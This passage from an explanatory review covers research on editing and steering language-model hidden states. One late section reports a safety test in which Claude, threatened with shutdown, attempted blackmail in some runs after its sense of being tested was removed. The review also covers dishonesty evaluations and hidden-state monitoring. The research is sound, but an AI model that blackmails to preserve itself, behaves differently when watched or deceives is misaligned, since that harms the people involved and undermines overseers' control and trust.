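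### Overwriting facts

Hernandez and colleagues then trained the map on 5,000 CounterFact records and tested it on 5,000 others. They edited layer 1 of GPT-J because editing early layers worked best. This makes sense if the middle MLP layers add facts about the subject, since an early edit changes what those layers receive. For occupations, it made little difference whether they edited an early or a middle layer.

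Hernandez et al. compared REMEDI with four alternatives. One states the new fact at the start of the prompt. Another replaces the entity's name with the name of an entity for which the new fact is true. For example, if the edit moves a company to London, the company's name is replaced with "Harrods". The other two change the model's weights.

| Method (GPT-J) | Efficacy | Specificity | Consistency | Fluency | Essence |
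|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt | 80.2 | 100 | 21.6 | 591 | 40.5 |
| Replaced name | 79.9 | 100 | 33.0 | 613 | 7.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100 | 33.6 | 599 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 381 | 28.6 |
| ROME | 100 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 620 | 27.0 |

REMEDI made the new answer more probable than the old one far more often than stating the fact did. The gap was nearly as large in Llama 2 13B (98% for REMEDI against 84% for stating the fact), so using a larger model didn't close it here, although it did for occupations. REMEDI also worked for attributes missing from its training data, where its efficacy was 95.5%, compared with 99.5% for attributes in that data.

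REMEDI's perfect specificity score follows from how the method works. It changes the model only when a program inserts the vector at the entity's name, so when a test prompt asks about a different entity, the original model answers. Stating the fact in the prompt scores 100 for the same reason. REMEDI's drawback is that someone has to find each mention of the entity and decide whether to edit it, whereas a weight edit applies automatically. A harder test would use prompts that name both the edited entity and a neighbor.

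The comparison with ROME also seems to overstate the difference. Hernandez and colleagues say that ROME changes facts about related entities about 21% of the time, which implies a specificity of about 79%. Meng and colleagues reported nearly the same score for ROME, 78.9%, but the unedited GPT-J scored only 83% on their measure. If both papers used the same measure, ROME lowered specificity by about 4 points, and most of the 21% are questions the original model also got wrong.

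### What an edit drags along

An edit should change one thing about an entity and leave it otherwise recognizable. The essence score measures how recognizable the entity remains by giving the model a prompt such as "London Bridge is" and comparing the texts it writes before and after the edit. The comparison uses tf-idf, which counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones.

REMEDI's score of 24.8 is well below the 40.5 for stating the fact in the prompt. Part of this gap probably arises because stating the fact often fails, and an attempt that has no effect preserves the entity very well. The scale is also hard to interpret because the model samples its text with some randomness, so even two texts from the unedited model would not score 100.

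After an edit that changes Leonhard Euler's field from mathematics to opera, GPT-J describes him as an opera composer who was born in Venice and studied in Rome. Italy was not part of the edit, but Hernandez and colleagues note that opera is more strongly associated with Italy than with Switzerland, so the model is following a real correlation. As with the park beside the Eiffel Tower, whether this is a success depends on what the user wanted. A novelist inventing a composer might welcome the Venetian birthplace, but someone who wanted to change only Euler's profession would not.

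Other edits clearly failed. After an edit gave Wiener schnitzel a Japanese origin, the model described it as an anime series. An edit making Munich the twin city of London led the model to write that London is a city in Munich. When an edit moved the sitcom *My Name Is Earl* to CBS, the model also moved its broadcast dates to the 1970s.

Hernandez and colleagues studied these correlations more systematically with ordinary nouns. They used a dataset in which people had listed typical features of 541 things, such as the green color of olives. They added a new feature to a noun, for example that an olive is made of metal, and measured how the probabilities of other statements about the olive changed.

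| Statements about the noun | Average change, fact in the prompt | Average change, REMEDI |
|---|---|---|
| Features that tend to accompany the new one (shiny) | +0.4 points | +7.1 points |
| Original features (green, edible) | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Random features | 0.0 | +0.2 |

The average change in the likelihood of the original features is small because larger increases and decreases partly cancel out. Some features became less likely, probably because they conflict with the new one. For example, a metal olive can still be green but can't be edible.

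The large increase for accompanying features reflects how Hernandez and colleagues trained REMEDI. They built the training set from pairs of features that tend to occur together, and trained the map to make one more likely when it inserted the other. The test measured the same effect on new pairs. The small effect on random features is better evidence that the edits are selective.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

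The same map can serve as a probe. To check whether GPT-J will place London Bridge correctly, the program computes one vector for "is located in London" and another for a false alternative, "is located in Arizona". It takes the dot product of each vector with the unedited hidden state at "London Bridge". If the false attribute has the higher product, the program predicts that GPT-J will answer wrongly. The program can also predict whether a model will fail to use a new fact in its prompt, by treating the new fact as the right answer and the old one as the alternative.

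Hernandez and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted errors that happened) and recall (the share of actual errors that the method predicted). REMEDI scored 0.39 for facts from training and 0.42 for facts in the prompt. A classifier trained on examples of GPT-J's correct and incorrect answers scored 0.94 on both.

F1 depends on how common errors are. GPT-J preferred the false answer for about 16% of the facts, so a program that predicted an error every time would score about 0.28. REMEDI's 0.39 is only a little better. The correlation between its predictions and the actual errors was 0.26 for facts from training and 0.24 for facts in the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, it was 0.05 or less.

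The method also requires the user to supply the right answer and a plausible wrong one. A user who has the right answer can usually just compare it with what the model writes.

One possible reason for the weak results is that Hernandez and colleagues trained their vectors for steering and then used them for reading, without the conversion that Park and colleagues' theory requires. That theory applies only to the last layer, though, so this is at most part of the explanation.

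### Taking the map from the model itself

REMEDI learns its map from thousands of training examples. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for maps the model already contains. They studied relations such as "plays the instrument", which connects Miles Davis to the trumpet.

Let $s$ be the hidden state at the end of "Miles Davis" in some middle layer, and $o$ the last hidden state of the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute some complicated function, $o = F(s)$. Near a particular subject $s_0$, calculus gives a simple approximation:

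$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0),$$

where the matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, describes how $o$ responds to small changes in $s$. The researchers computed this for eight musicians and averaged the results, which gave one matrix $W$ and one vector $b$ for the whole relation:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b.$$

They called this map a linear relational embedding, though $b$ makes it strictly an affine map. The factor $\beta$ is needed because the averaged Jacobian underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another. In four relations they checked, the underestimate was by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3. Without a correction, $b$ dominates and the map gives much the same answer for every subject. For GPT-J they set $\beta$ to 2.25.

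The map is faithful to the extent that it predicts the same next token as the full model for new subjects. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues tested 47 relations with over 10,000 facts and scored only the facts that the model gets right. For 48% of the relations, the map matched GPT-J's prediction on more than 60% of subjects.

Simpler maps did worse, including one that only added a fixed vector to $s$, as in the arithmetic with "king" and "queen". This suggests that adding one vector isn't enough to get from a musician to an instrument. Applying the map to the subject's initial embedding also did worse, which fits the idea that early layers add facts about the subject.

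The maps can also sometimes recover facts that a model fails to give. In one experiment, prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence again. GPT-J gave the true answer to only 2% of these prompts. For the England prompt, the researchers applied the map for capital cities to the hidden state at the last "England", where the correct output is London. Across all the relations tested this way, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time.

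### Editing by running the map backward

If the map takes Miles Davis to "trumpet", its inverse should show how to change his hidden state so that the model answers "guitar". Let $o'$ be the final hidden state for a guitarist, Cat Stevens. The edit is

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o),$$

where $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. The exact inverse works badly because $W$ nearly ignores some directions. Suppose

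$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the wanted change in the output is $(1, 0.1)$. The exact inverse gives an edit of $(0.5, 10)$, almost all of it in a direction that barely affects the output. Dropping that direction gives $(0.5, 0)$, which still produces most of the wanted change. In GPT-J, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, the researchers kept at most 243 directions for any relation.

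They counted an edit as a success if the new answer became the model's top prediction. The table compares edit success with how faithful each map was.

| Relation (GPT-J) | Map agrees with model | Edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective and its comparative | 98% | 94% |
| Country and capital | 88% | 99% |
| Musician and instrument | 59% | 76% |
| City and country | 44% | 89% |
| Star and constellation | 41% | 27% |
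| Person and father | 7% | 28% |
| Company and chief executive | 6% | 31% |

Relations with faithful maps were generally easier to edit (correlation 0.84). But for almost every relation, edits succeeded more often than the map agreed with the model. For cities and countries, the map predicted the right token less than half the time, yet nearly 90% of the edits worked. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model computes the relation the way the map does, as Wang and Veitch's results on truthfulness would suggest. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues also chose the layer and the number of directions for each relation to make edits succeed as often as possible.

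Replacing Miles Davis's whole hidden state with Cat Stevens's changes the answer to "guitar" about as reliably as the inverted map does. The inverted map would be the better method if it left the rest of Davis's biography unchanged, but the success score is based only on the instrument.

The inverse can also produce a direction for a single concept. For example, *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) gets a direction for being in France by applying the inverse of the cities-to-countries map to "France". Directions found this way classified examples better than a standard linear probe, and they also changed the model's output when used for steering.

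### Why only some relations are linear

GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear map that Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6% of its answers. They suggested that relations whose answers are people or companies may have too many possible answers for a single layer to encode linearly.

Some of the failures come from the Jacobian method itself. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to reproduce a model's answer probabilities without the Jacobian. For the tense of a sentence in Gemma 2 2B, the probe's agreement with the model had an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.48 for the Jacobian method. This doesn't show that a linear method would work for companies' chief executives, because a question about tense has only three answers and the probe had thousands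 of training examples. A trained probe may also find information that the model doesn't use to answer the question.

The scoring also creates errors in the other direction. Both the map and the model are scored only on the first token, and many universities' names begin with "University". *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) found that OLMo 3 7B answered "University" for 54 of the 91 people in that relation. A map can match these answers without containing any information about where a person studied.

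Even so, relations differ greatly, and how often a model has seen the facts explains part of the difference. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often each subject appeared near its object in the training text. The average count for a relation correlated at 0.82 with how often edits through the inverted map succeeded. Success rates were consistently above 90% once subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo 1B, regardless of how early in training the model reached that number.

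Models are also more accurate on relations that appear often in their training data, so a rare relation might fail to be linear because the model hasn't learned it. Constellations are an exception. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, even though the two names had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Edits still succeeded only 44% of the time, so the model had learned these facts in some form that a linear map captures poorly.

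Rohweder and colleagues propose that the faithfulness of a relation's linear map depends on how readily the subject alone brings the answer to the output. They also used a Jacobian, but computed it for the neutral prompt "France is known for", with other countries in place of France. They applied it to a subject's hidden state and checked how highly the model's answer to a specific question, such as what the country's capital is, ranked in the result. This measure uses no information about the relation, yet across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B it had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own linear map. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

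The two explanations are compatible, since the facts that often appear next to a name are probably what its owner is best known for. Few people are known for who their father is, and the map for fathers agreed with OLMo only 7.5% of the time. The number of possible answers also matters. Maps for a name's gender did better than the neutral prompt predicted, because there are only two possible answers, and maps for chief executives did worse.

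In some of the remaining failures, the name is mistaken for something else, so an edit would start from the wrong entity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the neutral prompt produced "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star rho01 Cnc, it produced references to machining, because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control.

### One map for several facts

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe a model in which linear edits would work perfectly. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store facts by making each subject's vector a sum of vectors for its attributes, such as birthplace, occupation and language. A small MLP picks out the requested attribute. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. Small transformers trained on artificial facts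 developed this structure. When the researchers gave the subjects new vectors for a different set of facts, the MLP picked out the correct attributes without retraining. To change a subject's birthplace in such a model, an editor would only have to subtract the vector for the old birthplace and add the vector for the new one.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation and found that many maps worked on each other's subjects. For example, the map from a country to its language worked to some extent within a group of relations that all involve countries. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as country or gender, instead of specific relations. This also explains why they could compress all 47 maps in GPT-J from 788 million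 numbers to under a million and still get better predictions than with the Jacobian maps. Their evidence on gender is weaker than it looks, because the maps agreed with the right answers only about 65% of the time, with just two possible answers.

Rohweder and colleagues found something similar when they separated the maps into $W$ and $b$. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The full map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. When they kept $b$ from that map but replaced $W$ with the one for largest cities, the result was still correct for 12. Using $b$ alone gave no correct capitals. So $b$ determines whether the map produces the capital or the largest city, while $W$ carries information about the country and is largely interchangeable between the two relations.

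This matters for editing because the inverted map uses only $W$. If two relations share the same $W$, an edit $\Delta s$ changes the output for both by $\beta W \Delta s$. An edit that uses Canada's hidden state to change Australia's capital from Canberra to Ottawa would then also push the answer for Australia's largest city away from Sydney, perhaps toward Toronto. The model would answer as if Australia were Canada, yet the edit would pass a test that covered only the capital.

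## Writing concepts into Claude's hidden states

An editor may want to swap one concept for another inside a model, so that every later answer reflects the change. An edit that makes the model treat Australia as Canada is an error only if the editor meant to change something narrower, such as Australia's capital. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tried swapping concepts in 2026. In one test, they swapped France for China inside Claude while it completed sentences about France's capital, language and continent, and Claude gave the answers for China.

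Most of the experiments described so far used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Anthropic ran its main tests on three commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (from smallest to largest).

### Directions for words a model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions in hidden states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, resembles the averaged Jacobian that Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues computed for single relations. Here the average covers 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

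$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer's hidden states at that position and all later ones. If $\gamma(y)$ is the output vector for the word $y$, then the J-lens vector for that word is $v_y = J_\ell^\top \gamma(y)$. The dot product $v_y^\top h$ estimates how strongly the hidden state $h$ pushes the model toward outputting $y$ in a typical context.

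Averaging across contexts separates a concept from its use in one prompt. Pushing a hidden state toward "spider" may raise the probability of "8" when a question is about legs, but it won't in most other contexts, so the average mainly keeps the link to the word "spider" itself.

In the middle layers, the highest-ranked words often name something that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they include "spider". When Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the ranking at successively later layers. The rankings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and they show the next word in the last few.

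Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the global workspace, which some neuroscientists think makes a small amount of information available to many processes in the brain at once. If the comparison holds, many parts of the network read the same vector, so changing that vector should change many different answers.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the components of their method aren't new. The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Li and colleagues had already used the logit lens to find the unstated intermediate step in answering a question, and to change the answer by editing hidden states along the directions they found. The J-lens adds a correction for what later layers do to a hidden state. In all three Claude models, swapping concepts along J-lens vectors changed the answer more often than swapping them along logit-lens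 vectors.

It also beat the tuned lens, a similar tool that researchers train to predict the model's output. The tuned lens predicts Claude's next word best at every layer and the J-lens predicts it worst, so here too, better prediction didn't mean better steering.

In Park and colleagues' terms, $v_y$ is a reading vector. Gurnee and colleagues also use it to write to hidden states, without the conversion that the theory requires at the last layer. Skipping this conversion could have caused some of their failed edits.

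### Exchanging one concept for another

To exchange a source concept $s$ for a target $t$, the program writes the hidden state as $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$ plus a remainder perpendicular to both vectors, then swaps the two coefficients. This simplifies to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

If "spider" has a coefficient of 3 and "ant" a coefficient of 1, the edit adds $2(v_{\text{ant}} - v_{\text{spider}})$. The swap is therefore a steering vector whose strength is the source's coefficient minus the target's. The program applies it at every token across a band of middle layers.

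In the question about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. When Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed its answer to the Chinese word for "long". Swaps also work on words Claude plans to write. Claude was about to end a line of verse with "the coming fight", but after "fight" was swapped for "light", it wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

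Gurnee and colleagues then tested 50 questions with one unspoken middle step, replacing the concept in that step with a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5 and in 70% in each of the larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

To check whether the vector for "ant" simply contained some of the vector for "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that later layers computed the new answer from the new animal.

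The France test was part of a harder experiment that tested whether a single swap works for several questions. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps for each question. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), or 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

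Most failures occurred when the source concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector before the edit. The formula for the swap partly explains this, because the edit adds almost nothing when $c_s$ is close to $c_t$. But it doesn't explain why a number is so weakly present along its vector when the model is plainly using that number. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the supposed workspace, or represent them along directions different from the vectors for the number words.

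The J-lens has a vector only for concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", for example, has no single vector, so it appears as two separate words. This limitation probably accounts for some of the failures too.

### Does the rest of a concept vector matter?

An ordinary steering vector might have worked just as well. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers computed such a vector by averaging the hidden states for prompts that imply the same middle step, such as China, and subtracting the average over all the middle steps. They then split the vector into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically made up only 10–15% of the vector's variance.

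| What the researchers swapped | New answer comes first |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the words | 60% |
| J-lens part of the ordinary vector | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original value | 6% |

Most of an ordinary concept vector therefore contributed little to the answer, and that small contribution came mostly from later layers converting that part back into the J-lens form. This fits Shafran and Geva's finding that most directions barely affect a model's output.

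This result doesn't show that Claude reasons only with J-lens vectors. Wang and Veitch's test for truthfulness used the best possible edit at each location, whereas the remainder here is only what was left over from an average. A vector trained to work outside the J-lens directions might do much better.

Anthropic also published commentaries on the work from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Neel Nanda, whose commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version of the lens. It sorts hidden states into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each and gives little weight to the noisy ones. This version finds the middle steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but the improvement may or may not carry over to editing hidden states.

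### Which consequences follow from a swap?

GPT-J answered only 7% of MQuAKE's chain questions correctly after being edited with MEMIT. The swaps in Claude succeed far more often, but the model's task is easier. After a weight edit, the model has to retrieve the new fact at the right moment and then reason from it. A swap inserts the result of the first step directly, at every token and in many layers, so the model only has to take the next step. This mostly avoids the problem that probably limits weight edits, which is that the new fact arrives too late for the layers that need it.

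However, these edits don't change every behavior related to a concept. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the concept of Spanish with French while it processed the accompanying question. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to questions like the first two on nearly every trial but had little effect on the other two tasks.

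They interpret this as a difference between flexible reasoning, which uses the workspace, and automatic processing, which doesn't. This experiment may have a simpler explanation. The swap covered only the question's tokens, so Claude could continue the passage using the passage's unedited hidden states.

A second experiment avoids that problem by editing every token. Claude read text with lines of a fixed width while the researchers swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties in its hidden states. When asked how long a line was, Claude answered 65 instead of 46. When it continued the text, it broke the line in the same place as it did without the edit. Number words were absent from the J-lens rankings while Claude continued the text, and swapping two absent concepts changes almost nothing. Claude must therefore have tracked the line length in another form that the edit didn't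 reach.

A model can therefore hold the same information in several forms and use them for different tasks. Editing one form changes only the tasks that use it, so the right edit depends on the user's purpose. Someone who wants Claude to write in French would probably do better with an ordinary steering vector, like the ones Luo and colleagues used to change the output language of smaller models.

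### Removing concepts and training them in

Removing a concept can also change behavior. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from the model's middle layers. The model then mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

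The edit was very effective at controlling what Claude wrote about being tested, and it also changed Claude's behavior in a way that none of the removed words describes. It may have been broader than intended, since a model can use a concept like "fake" to judge an email as well as to judge whether it is being tested. In most of the edited runs, Claude still refused to commit blackmail, saying it was wrong.

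The researchers also put concepts into hidden states by training. They stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it on reflections based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarize work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

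Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had risen in the J-lens rankings. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. This is good evidence that the training worked largely through those directions. A second test, on deceptive role-play, gave less clear evidence. Removing 63 directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

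### Asking Claude about an inserted concept

In a test called concept injection, researchers add a vector for a concept to a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it notices anything. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found in earlier work that models can sometimes report the injected concept.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a version with J-lens vectors. They told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought and asked it to name the thought. They also wrote the start of Claude's answer, which claimed to have detected one. With no vector added, the most likely next word was "elephant". When they added the vector for a concept such as "lightning" to the hidden states for the user's message, Claude named that concept in most trials.

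This is weak evidence that Claude notices an inserted concept, since it also named an elephant when nothing had been inserted. It is better evidence that an edit can affect later text. The researchers changed only the hidden states for the user's message, but the effect appeared in Claude's answer. The word "lightning" didn't appear in that answer until Claude had to name its thought, so an inserted concept can stay out of the text until Claude needs it to answer a question.

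Attention has to carry the concept from the message to the answer. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that pass on J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. With these heads switched off, Claude named the injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

### Editing a description of a hidden state

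Swaps work with single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a way to edit a hidden state by rewriting a few paragraphs of text. It uses two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of it.
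- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original hidden state.

The researchers first train both networks on summaries written by another Claude model, because otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense. They then train the two together so that the reconstruction matches the original as closely as possible. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that allow better reconstructions. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in hidden states.

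The reconstructor is similar to REMEDI. It runs text through the model's first layers and applies a learned affine map to the last token's hidden state to get a vector. The main difference is that training the reconstructor requires no examples with known answers, but its training objective doesn't reward changing what the model says, while REMEDI's does.

In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, a small share of a concept vector's variance accounted for most of its effect. A reconstruction could therefore capture 80% of the variance in a hidden state and still miss much of what matters for the output, which could be a serious weakness for editing.

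Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did edit descriptions and write the results back. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the hidden state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, then ran both versions through the reconstructor $R$. The difference gives a steering vector:

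$$\Delta = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original}), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}.$$

At strengths of 0.5 and above, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers reported a success rate of roughly 50%. Some of the failures were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". These edits are large, since a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the hidden state.

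Replacing the hidden state with the reconstruction from the edited description had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6. Replacement discards everything the description left out, while adding the difference keeps the original hidden state. The choice of layer probably matters as well, because replacement consistently produced "mouse" in the older Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

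In the couplet experiment, the edited description contained the word the researchers wanted Claude to write. A second experiment used an edit that did not contain the desired answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions before the request included a formula that rewarded even numbers. Without steering, Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description at one token of the formula to say that even numbers were penalized, then steered Claude using the difference between the original and edited descriptions. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change, and it still always answered with a number.

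Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what Claude believed about the reward. However, Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number when the formula is missing. Any edit that weakened its representation of the reward could have produced the same result, even if Claude never came to represent a penalty. A comparison with random vectors can't rule this out. The results also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce them through Anthropic's public interface.

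The descriptions also contain mistakes, often getting the theme of a text right but inventing details, such as a source the text never cites. An editor who rewrites an invented detail may be changing something that the hidden state doesn't contain. Deleting true statements from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for identifying which statements to trust.

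The method takes more compute than the J-lens, which needs only one matrix per layer. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions to check that their content had some bearing on Claude's behavior, not to improve on existing steering methods.

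### What Anthropic uses these tools for

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely toward safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. The team emphasizes reading hidden states, both to catch misbehavior that a model doesn't mention in its output and to find the causes afterward. Descriptions of hidden states have already helped researchers investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

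One reason for the shift is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning shows less of what it is doing. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect hidden states.
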